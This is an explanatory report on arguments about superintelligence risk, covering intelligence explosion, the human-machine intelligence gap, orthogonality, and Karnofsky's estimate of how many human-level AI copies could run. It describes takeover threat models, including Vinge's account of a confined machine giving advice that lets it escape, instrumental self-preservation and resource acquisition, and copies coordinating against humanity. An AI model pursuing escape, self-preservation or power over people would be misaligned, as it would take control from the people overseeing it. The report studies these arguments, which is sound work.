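# Intelligence explosion and the gap between human and machine intelligence as premises in arguments about superintelligence risk

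## The argument from superior machines and its two premises

Proponents of the argument from superior machines hold that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will become more capable than people, and that people could then permanently lose control of their future or die out. Most versions rest on two premises. The first is that machines will come to exceed people, either because each machine is more intelligent than a person or because there are enormous numbers of machines about as able as a person. The second is that machines will take over the work of improving machines, so their lead could grow very fast. Both premises are disputed, and a person can accept one and reject the other.

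Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is a system about as capable as one person across most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is a system far more capable than people in virtually all domains. Authors differ on how capable it must be. Some mean a system well beyond the most gifted individual, while Connor Leahy and co-authors, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), expect one that surpasses all of humanity together. The intelligence gap is the difference in cognitive ability between machines and a stated group of people, on stated tasks.

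Takeoff is the transition from AGI to superintelligence, and it is called fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems develop more capable AI systems, which are then better at doing the same. If this makes capability grow very rapidly, the result is an intelligence explosion. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape events.

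### From Turing to Bostrom

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) asked listeners to assume that thinking machines were possible and consider the consequences. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. They would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage, therefore, people should expect them to take control. Turing gave no further argument in that passage for the step from superior ability to control, and he did not always treat it as automatic. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another remark from 1951, in which Turing imagined people keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but still feeling greatly humbled.

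The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism by which machines could come to far surpass human intelligence. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, finds it in a 1959 paper, along with the idea that such machines would need human-friendly goals. In the widely cited later version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. This reasoning needs closer examination, which follows later in the report.

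Good opens the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so the paper is not mainly a warning. He wrote that the first one would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, which did not happen.

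Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the docility condition the main problem. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that Good had captured the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge also argued that confinement would fail, because a machine that thought a million times faster than the people confining it would have years, by its own clock, to devise helpful advice that would also let it escape. Built-in rules would work little better, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and competition would favour unrestricted machines. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

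The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Brundage's review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), identified two theses about goals as critical. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, are useful for very different final goals. Bostrom concluded that catastrophe is the likely default outcome of superintelligence unless its designers take great care over its goals. Brundage found this persuasive but thought the book had hardly settled whether a rapid intelligence explosion is plausible.

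### The argument in five steps

With the detail removed, the argument goes like this:

1. Machines will come to exceed people, in intelligence or in number.
2. Machines will help to build better machines, so the gap may open fast.
3. Greater intelligence brings power over people and resources.
4. The systems with this power may be misaligned.
5. People may therefore lose control for good.

The following sections cover steps 1 and 2, which are the two premises. They also cover step 3, since a gap in ability matters to this argument only if it brings power. Step 4 has a large literature of its own and is discussed only where the size of the gap, or how fast it opens, is relevant.

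Published versions divide the ground differently, and the differences show how much weight each step has to bear. In the reconstruction by Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, self-improvement supports only the claim that superintelligence within this century is a serious possibility. The takeover itself follows from the power of such a system together with the two theses about goals. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, does without an explosion altogether. The six premises there, each about the period up to 2070, are these:

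- it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents;
- there are strong incentives to build them;
- aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy;
- some of the misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways;
- the problem grows until humanity has lost all power;
- that outcome is an existential catastrophe.

The level of ability Carlsmith requires is also lower than superintelligence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates it as outperforming the best humans on some set of tasks that confer power today, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, engineering and persuasion. A gap that took decades to open could still satisfy steps 1, 3 and 4, but a fast takeoff leaves people less time to notice and repair a fault and makes it easier for one project to get far ahead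 of all the others.

Readers who accept the first four steps could also disagree over whether the conclusion, step 5, describes a catastrophe, because definitions differ. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as failures to survive. They exclude what they call mere loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but allow people considerable freedom in their personal lives. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count it as an existential outcome if humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, with no realistic way of restoring it, even if people go on living in prosperity.

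### Why misalignment is a separate premise

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives a common summary of the danger: a superintelligent system would be so much better than people at planning and execution that it could outmanoeuvre any human effort to control it. This leaves open whether the system would try to do so.

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states the missing assumption that superintelligence does not imply benevolence. Some philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant would deny this, because they think a more rational being understands better what morality requires and is better able to act on it. If so, a wide enough gap between machine and human intelligence might itself protect humans. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the standard reply. Brundage illustrates it with an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose final goal is to count the blades of grass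 in a yard. Such an agent would be very odd, but its description contains no contradiction.

If the orthogonality thesis is true, a superintelligence could have almost any goal, but it would not necessarily have a dangerous one. To conclude that it would, the argument also needs a claim about how people actually build these systems, such as Carlsmith's third premise, which concerns the relative difficulty of building aligned and misaligned agents. Instrumental convergence then explains why a misaligned system could be dangerous without being hostile, since resources and continued operation help with most goals. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that this does not imply that every capable AI must seek power, because whether a given system does so depends on its objective and constraints.

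*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats superior capability and conflicting goals separately. If an explosion happens, we should expect AI systems that can outsmart people and whose combined cognitive capabilities dwarf humanity's. If their goals also conflict with human interests, they may prefer a world in which they are fully in control. The paper accepts that there are reasonable arguments for expecting misalignment by default, without a concerted effort to prevent it. But those arguments concern training and testing, and no measurement of the gap between human and machine intelligence could replace them.

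Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne approach the same point by asking how humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. Failing both, the systems might have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. In the last two cases, humanity survives even though AI becomes extremely powerful. They doubt that any one of these protections is dependable, which is a reason for worry, but their doubts about goals and oversight go beyond the premise that machines will become more intelligent than humans.

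### Necessary, sufficient, or a reason to start worrying

Claims about the gap vary in strength. They may treat it as a necessary condition for catastrophe, meaning that catastrophe cannot happen without it, or as a sufficient condition, meaning that it guarantees catastrophe. They may also treat it as a signal for concern, meaning that observing it makes it reasonable to begin taking precautions, even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for catastrophe.

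A family lives beside a river. Water enters their house when the gauge upstream reads four metres, and this evening it reads two. The daughter wants to start carrying furniture upstairs. Her brother objects that two metres has never flooded anything. Their mother remarks that their worst flood came from a burst water main in a dry summer. None of these statements contradicts the others. The brother denies that a reading of two metres is sufficient for a flood, and the mother denies that a high river is necessary for one, but the daughter has claimed neither. She treats the reading as a signal, and whether she is right depends on how fast the water is rising and how long it takes to move the furniture.

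In 2015 Brundage complained of opinion pieces that cited the limitations of the AI of the time as though they refuted Bostrom. Bostrom had argued that keeping superintelligent systems safe is hard enough to justify serious research even if they are decades away, and the weakness of existing systems does not refute that. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that superhuman cognitive performance is not sufficient for existential danger, because its effects depend on what a system can reach, what it has authority to do, and whether safeguards hold. They also argue that broad superiority is not necessary for serious risk, since a specialised system can do great harm if it is widely deployed or has a critical role. They do not claim that moderately capable systems could cause an existential catastrophe, which would need a credible pathway of its own. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do consider roughly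 human-level systems a possible threat to humanity's survival. If they are right, superintelligence is not necessary even for the worst outcomes.

Some of the disagreement is real. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used an ensemble of language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and compare their optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk from AI. Of 9,182 pairs of opposing conclusions, the study classed 82% as real conflicts and 18% as compatible, meaning that one person could hold both. Among the conflicting pairs, about 40% of the underlying differences were about causes and effects, 26% about forecasts and only 11% about values. These figures are rough, because language models did the sorting and most of the speakers were not answering each other, but they suggest that clearing up confusions would leave most of the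 dispute unresolved.

One of the study's pairs is the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers catastrophic risks overstated, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who considers permanent control of superintelligence impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure. Koçak and colleagues traced four further differences to the question of how gradually capability will arrive.

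People who agree about the size of the gap can still disagree about how fast it would open, and an answer to either question can leave open when to act. The rest of the inquiry addresses how large a gap between machines and people would be dangerous, how fast such a gap could open, and when there is reason to be concerned, perhaps long before it has opened.

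## What it means for a machine to be more intelligent than people

Anyone who claims that a machine is more intelligent than people has to say which tasks and which people they mean. *Superintelligence is coming soon*, an AI Myths web page critical of the idea of superintelligence, points out that a pocket calculator is far better than any human at arithmetic and a dog is better at catching drug smugglers. Arguments about superintelligence risk concern broad ability rather than such narrow skills, so researchers have tried to define ability across many tasks at once. The most ambitious attempt covers every task that a computer could simulate.

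### An average over all computable tasks

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula.

In their framework, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, including a program or a person pressing keys. On each turn the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Almost any game, puzzle or test fits this pattern. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will show when two coins land. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the winnings are the reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always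 to guess one head, but an intelligent player would eventually notice if they were biased and change its guesses.

The agent's score is a weighted sum of how well it does in all of them:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment in $E$, the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that needs a 20-bit program counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10 bits.

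Some environments have to count more than others, because there are infinitely many and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Agents that reason this way do well on the measure.

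The results are sensible for simple machines. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, would get a very low score because it could only play chess. A crude program that only records which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, has the highest possible score by construction. Legg and Hutter had no score for human beings. They wondered whether a human score might be unimpressive compared with that of some learning algorithms, since much of the brain specialises in handling information from the human senses.

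Nobody can use the universal intelligence measure to calculate the gap between machines and people, because no agent's exact score is computable. The score depends on the shortest program that describes each environment, and no general method exists for finding that program. One could estimate the score by testing an agent on a random sample of environments and taking a weighted average, but Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test is not straightforward.

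Program length also depends on the reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to write the description. Legg and Hutter knew that a different reference machine could change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that without this restriction, an agent can score close to the maximum however stupid its behaviour is, while AIXI scores close to the minimum. The reference machines they constructed give most of the weight to a world where an agent loses all future reward as soon as it departs from that behaviour. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". These machines are too contrived for anyone to choose them for comparing real systems, but nobody has found a principled way to pick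 the right one.

Researchers also disagree about whether an average of this kind is what we want to know. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts out knowing nothing about our world, whereas Google's self-driving system drives well here but would do worse in environments unrelated to driving. People who worry about AI are worried about this world. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, mentions the option of counting only tasks of present and future human interest. Someone would then have to decide which tasks those are.

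### Speed, numbers and quality

The Legg-Hutter measure leaves out speed, because the agent and the environment take turns and the agent can take as long as it likes over each one. A copy of a human mind that ran a thousand times faster would therefore get the same score as the original, although it would be a formidable competitor. Legg and Hutter left speed out deliberately. They argue that we do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses: a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person merely because its brain was smaller.

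Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* counts speed as one of three forms that superintelligence could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises all three. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is especially good at work that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot, even if it is no faster than a person at anything else.

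The guide suggests that a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one person would. A "tenfold" lead can be a precise claim about speed or numbers, but it is at best a figure of speech when applied to quality, because it is unclear what ten times the quality would mean.

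Companies and governments are already collective intelligences, and they can be slower than their members. A shop assistant can stop a thief in seconds, but the company may have taken months or years to work out the procedures that put the assistant there. Bostrom thinks each of the three forms could eventually develop the other two, so the differences between them may be temporary.

### Which people, and with which tools

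*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) compared a superintelligence with the best human brains. The usually quoted definition, from Bostrom's 2014 book, requires only that it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", without specifying which humans.

Genewein and colleagues define an AGI as a system that performs about as well as today's median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence has to be better than large groups of experts in virtually every area of human activity. As a rough minimum, it should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology, and it should take no more than about a tenth of the time. For example, 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 years of work in total, and the machine would have to do better within about a year.

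Some definitions of superintelligence compare machines with people at a fixed date, because technology, textbooks and education make people more capable and so keep raising the standard of "human performance". At the extreme, no machine could ever meet that standard, because people could match a superintelligence at any task by first inventing one and then giving it the task. Ten years with the technology of 2010 would not be enough to invent one. Bostrom's book also ties the threshold for collective superintelligence to the early twenty-first century. By the standards of the Pleistocene, humanity today might already be close to a collective superintelligence.

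The report considers but rejects another definition, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. This definition could set the bar considerably higher, since people may be able to use AI to greatly extend their own abilities. It could also suggest that people had become unnecessary, when they would still be needed to get results that people find useful.

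Comparing a machine with the experts of a fixed date has a drawback for assessing risk. People dealing with a dangerous system in 2035 would have the tools of 2035, including other AI systems if they could trust them, so a system far ahead of the experts of 2010 might be only slightly ahead of the people facing it. The definitions also leave a wide gap, since a machine that matched but did not surpass human experts across a broad set of tasks would be well above the report's threshold for AGI and well below its threshold for superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues accept that one could arguably call such a machine a form of superintelligence, so two people could agree about what it can do and still disagree about what to call it.

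### One system against four comparison classes

Whether a machine counts as more intelligent than people depends partly on how the two are compared. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a test that gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on this test.

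A simplified version might have 100 projects, ten from each of ten trades. Fable 5.2 reaches the professional standard in 41 of them, including four of the ten in architecture. The human figures here are invented for illustration. A median adult reaches the standard in five projects. A top architect reaches it in all ten architecture projects and five of the others. A firm that employs a professional in every trade reaches it in all 100. An architect who uses Fable 5.2 does the ten architecture projects herself and submits the model's work for the rest, so she reaches it in 10 + 37 = 47.

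| Comparison class | Projects done to standard | Lead of Fable 5.2 (41 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| A median adult | 5 | +36 |
| A top architect | 15 | +26 |
| A firm with a professional in every trade | 100 | −59 |
| An architect using Fable 5.2 | 47 | −6 |

The machine is the same in every row, but it is ahead of each person working alone and behind both the firm and the architect who uses it. The choice of tasks can also reverse the result. If we count only the architecture projects, the top architect beats the machine by ten to four.

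The last row would look similar for almost any system. A person with access to a machine can always submit its work unchanged, so the machine cannot outperform the two together unless the person makes its work worse. Otherwise it can at most match them, and it would then meet the definition that Genewein and colleagues decided against.

### Why the distance is hard to state

The lead of 36 projects in the first row is a difference in test results and does not translate into an amount of intelligence. Suppose we add 100 easy projects that both Fable 5.2 and the median adult can do. The machine's score goes from about eight times the adult's (41 against 5) to about a third higher (141 against 105), although neither has become more or less able. The ratio between two test scores depends on how many easy and hard questions the testers included, so we cannot use it to conclude that one system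 is "twice as intelligent" as another.

IQ does not help define what it means for a machine to be more intelligent than people, because an IQ score describes a person's position among other people. AI Myths discusses a hypothetical machine with an IQ of 3,000. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, that would be 193 standard deviations above the average, and there have never been enough people for such a position to exist. A single number works tolerably well for humans because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. As Legg and Hutter point out, IQ tests also assume that the person taking them is not just a collection of specialised procedures for answering IQ questions, but a computer program could be.

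*My Childhood Role Model* (2008), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, sketches the scale of intelligence without units. Yudkowsky argued that the range seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein because we deal socially only with other humans. On a line that also includes a mouse and a chimpanzee, the idiot and Einstein are close together near the left, since they have the same brain parts and perhaps some minor genetic differences, and the line continues far to the right. If he is right, a machine that had progressed from mouse to chimpanzee would have only a short distance to cover from the least able human to the most brilliant, and there would be no reason for its progress to end there.

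The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. The two may have been comparing different things. Yudkowsky was comparing brain designs, which are very similar in any two humans. But small differences in design can have large effects on what a mind achieves, and Einstein achieved far more than most people. The diagram gives some reason to think developers would need few new ideas to get a machine across the human range of intelligence, but it does not show how much work or time they would need.

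Yudkowsky took the examples for the right-hand end of the line from science fiction and conceded that fiction is not evidence. The same essay gives a better argument that minds can be much more intelligent than ours. Human brains evolved for hunting and for disputes over food, and people have to concentrate hard to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. It would be surprising if such brains were close to the best possible design for doing physics.

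Other researchers doubt that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, argues in a passage quoted by AI Myths that all known intelligent systems, including octopuses and humans, are highly specialised in being what they are. LeCun holds a similar view. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that he said in December 2025 that general intelligence does not exist and that people use the term for human-level intelligence, which only appears general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called this "just plain incorrect". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, Hassabis thinks such arguments confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that human brains are extremely general even though they may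 not be able to learn everything.

Someone can reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence and still expect machines to overtake people at everything that matters, so the dispute over that idea has less bearing on the risk argument than one might expect. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), co-written by LeCun, proposes replacing AGI as a goal with systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. That is close to what many people mean by superintelligence.

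One can also compare two agents without a single scale. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, treats intelligence as having many dimensions and says that it increases when an agent improves on at least one and gets worse on none. By the same rule, a machine that was better than people at some tasks and worse at none would be more intelligent than people, however the tasks were weighted. If the machine were better at some tasks and worse at others, whether it was more intelligent would depend on the weights.

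### Uneven ability in 2026

Present AI systems have abilities that vary more from task to task than any person's do, a pattern researchers call jagged. Genewein and colleagues expect this to persist for some time, so that the first system to reach the median human level across most tasks will already be superhuman at many of them.

Some of the most extreme examples from 2026 are in mathematics. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) describes six papers from December in which an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. Genewein and colleagues mention another proof made with AI, about the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion.

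The natural comparison for these problems is with the whole mathematical profession. Nobody has put tens of thousands of coordinated experts on one of them for ten years, so we cannot say whether the results would meet the DeepMind report's standard, even within mathematics. But everyone who tried to solve these problems without AI had failed.

On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on ordinary paid work, the best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026. That is a very large improvement in 13 months, but in the month of the Riemann proof, a leading model still fell short of a freelance professional on nearly three in five projects.

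Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, show how quickly a weakness can disappear. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced the test in March, when humans could solve all of its environments and leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The 30-point difference shows that a score also depends on the test conditions. Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, higher than Astra, according to Mowshowitz's post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

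An overall average would hide most of this unevenness. A system that was superhuman at mathematics but below professional standard at freelance work might be rated "roughly human", although no human has such a profile. Whether machines seem to have overtaken people depends on which of these abilities one looks at. Which abilities are ahead matters for the risk argument because some bring more power than others, as a later section discusses. The weak spots are poor evidence of a lasting limit, since ARC-AGI-3 was one of them in March but no longer was by November.

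### Does the argument use one notion of intelligence?

So far intelligence has meant success at tasks that do not include moral judgement. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think this definition hides a mistake in the standard argument for superintelligence risk. They reduce the argument to two claims. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

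Müller and Cannon say that the claim about control concerns general intelligence, the broad kind that people have but more of it, while the claim about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. They think each claim is true when read this way. But the conclusion does not follow if "intelligence" means something different in each claim.

They then try using one meaning, general intelligence, for both claims. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds. Even someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that there are better things to do. We should expect a mind far more intelligent than ours to be able to do this too, so it is doubtful that it could have just any goal.

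Suppose instead that both claims are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo, DeepMind's superhuman program for the board game Go, has plenty of it within the game, but endangers nobody because it considers nothing outside the game. To become dangerous, such a program would have to step back from the board and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare this with the difference between a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for the best way to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They ask why an AI that can step back as the general does would stop before considering whether winning at Go is worth so much. Writers on AI risk seem willing to imagine a Go program concluding that it should kill all humans to improve its chances, but not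 that some things are more important than winning at Go.

Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both claims. Stepping back from the board is a way of finding better means to win. A superintelligent AI could also reflect on its final goal, but to judge whether another goal would be better, it needs a standard, and the one it has is its current goal. An AI whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible will assess whether changing that goal would lead to more paper clips. Usually it would not, so the AI keeps its goal. But if a more powerful AI promised a huge number of paper clips in return for a change of goal, and threatened destruction otherwise, the paper-clip maker would agree because that would lead to more paper clips.

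The thoughts that the Go program never seems to reach have a similar explanation. An agent may be able to consider a statement without being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins. A superintelligent Go program would understand the claim that keeping the promise is better, and would reject it.

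Häggström acknowledges that the weak point of this reply is the meaning it gives to "better". Most of the reply fails if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that knows them will act on them. Philosophers dispute each of these conditions, and Häggström doubts that all three hold. As long as they might not, some risk remains. People might not be safe even if all three do hold. For example, if the true morality demanded as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might replace human beings with something that produces pleasure more efficiently. Häggström also admits that the reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable goal such as making paper clips.

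Häggström's argument is stronger, mainly because a claim about risk needs less support than a guarantee of safety. People revise their goals, which shows that some intelligent beings do, but the risk would disappear only if every sufficiently intelligent machine did so too and arrived at goals compatible with human survival. Müller and Cannon do show that the first premise is easier to defend when it is stated in terms of the ability to achieve goals, without assuming that the machine is like a person in other ways. The Legg-Hutter measure already takes this approach, since the environment supplies the reward and a high score does not indicate which goals an agent would choose for itself. Although Müller and Cannon reject the standard argument, they accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people design or use it badly.

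## Machines of human ability in very large numbers

The first premise could be true even if no machine ever became more intelligent than a person, because people can run as many copies of a program as their computers allow. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known case for this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He argued that AI systems about as capable as people could kill, enslave or forcibly contain us all if they rivalled humanity in population and resources. They would not need the ability to out-plan everyone and invent overwhelming weapons, which Bostrom and others had imagined a superintelligence would have.

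### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level AI appears around 2036 and can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. The steps from there are:

1. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it.
2. Its developer can therefore use the computers that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year.
3. The copies earn money to pay for more computers, and they find ways to run more copies on each computer. Their number could soon reach billions.
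4. With the skills of well-paid scientists, engineers and traders, they build up an economy at least as large as the human one.
5. They get control of property and servers that people cannot shut down.
6. If they then coordinate against humanity, they can win.

Karnofsky's conclusion is about what AI systems could do, and he leaves aside whether they would want to do it. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building systems that work together to overthrow humanity. He thinks the possibility alone is already a reason to worry, since very few things could end civilisation if they tried. He compares the copies to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet.

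Step 3 matters more than it may seem. Several hundred million copies would be over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, but equal to only 5–10% of the world's roughly five billion people of working age. The copies would have to multiply before they could rival humanity in numbers.

### The copy calculation

The figure in step 2 comes from a single division:

$$\text{copy-years} = \frac{\text{operations used in training}}{\text{operations one copy uses in a year}}$$

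Karnofsky based the inputs on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute (computing power) human-level AI would need. Training takes 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, and one copy uses 10<sup>14</sup> a second. Over a year, or about 3.16 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, a copy uses 3.16 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Dividing 10<sup>30</sup> by that gives about 320 million copy-years, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million.

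A copy-year is one copy working for one year. The number of copies that can run at once depends on how quickly the developer trained the model, because faster training takes more machines. *Counting AGIs*, a later attempt at the same problem, gives 100 days as a common length for a training run. A developer who used 10<sup>30</sup> operations to train a model in 100 days could run about 1.2 billion copies at once.

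Neither input is a central estimate from Cotra's report. Karnofsky's running cost is a tenth of the central figure, and his training run is about ten times the central estimate of what would be available in 2036. If each input could be ten times higher or lower, the number of copy-years changes like this:

| Operations in training | 10<sup>13</sup> a second per copy | 10<sup>14</sup> a second per copy | 10<sup>15</sup> a second per copy |
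|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>29</sup> | 320 million | 32 million | 3.2 million |
| 10<sup>30</sup> | 3.2 billion | 320 million | 32 million |
| 10<sup>31</sup> | 32 billion | 3.2 billion | 320 million |

The largest figure is 10,000 times the smallest. Either input could plausibly be off by a factor of ten, since informed people disagree by that much about how much computation it takes to match the human brain. In a 2020 report that *Counting AGIs* quotes, Carlsmith thought 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would more likely than not be enough, while a reader commenting on the paper prefers 10<sup>14</sup>.

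The two inputs also tend to rise together, though not equally, because a larger model takes more computation to train and to run. If developers make a model ten times larger and train it on ten times as much data, training takes 100 times as many operations but running takes only ten times as many, so the computers that trained it can run ten times as many copies as before. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy used this rule to estimate that OpenAI could run 300,000 copies of GPT-4 on the computers that trained it, then three million of the next model and 30 million of the one after.

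If human-level AI arrives early, after a smaller training run, its first population will probably be smaller too. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, lists Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as the largest known. Karnofsky's hypothetical run is 2,000 times larger. At the recent growth rate of about five times a year, developers would need almost five years to reach that size. If 10<sup>28</sup> operations were enough, the same division would give only 3.2 million copy-years.

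Another check is the world's stock of AI chips, which by January 2026 was equivalent to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 processors, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). On paper, an H100 performs about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*). Running at full speed for a year, 15 million of them would perform just under 10<sup>30</sup> operations, so Karnofsky's developer would have needed every AI chip in the world.

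### What one copy is worth

The division treats each copy as one worker. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) shows how much the result depends on that assumption. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a token from GPT-5 were worth as much as a token of human thought, the model's output would match the thinking of 80 million people.

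On software tasks that take a person an hour, however, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. By that measure, it was doing the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two approaches to estimate seven million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing the same computing power by 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, an estimate of the brain's speed, gives about 100,000 people.

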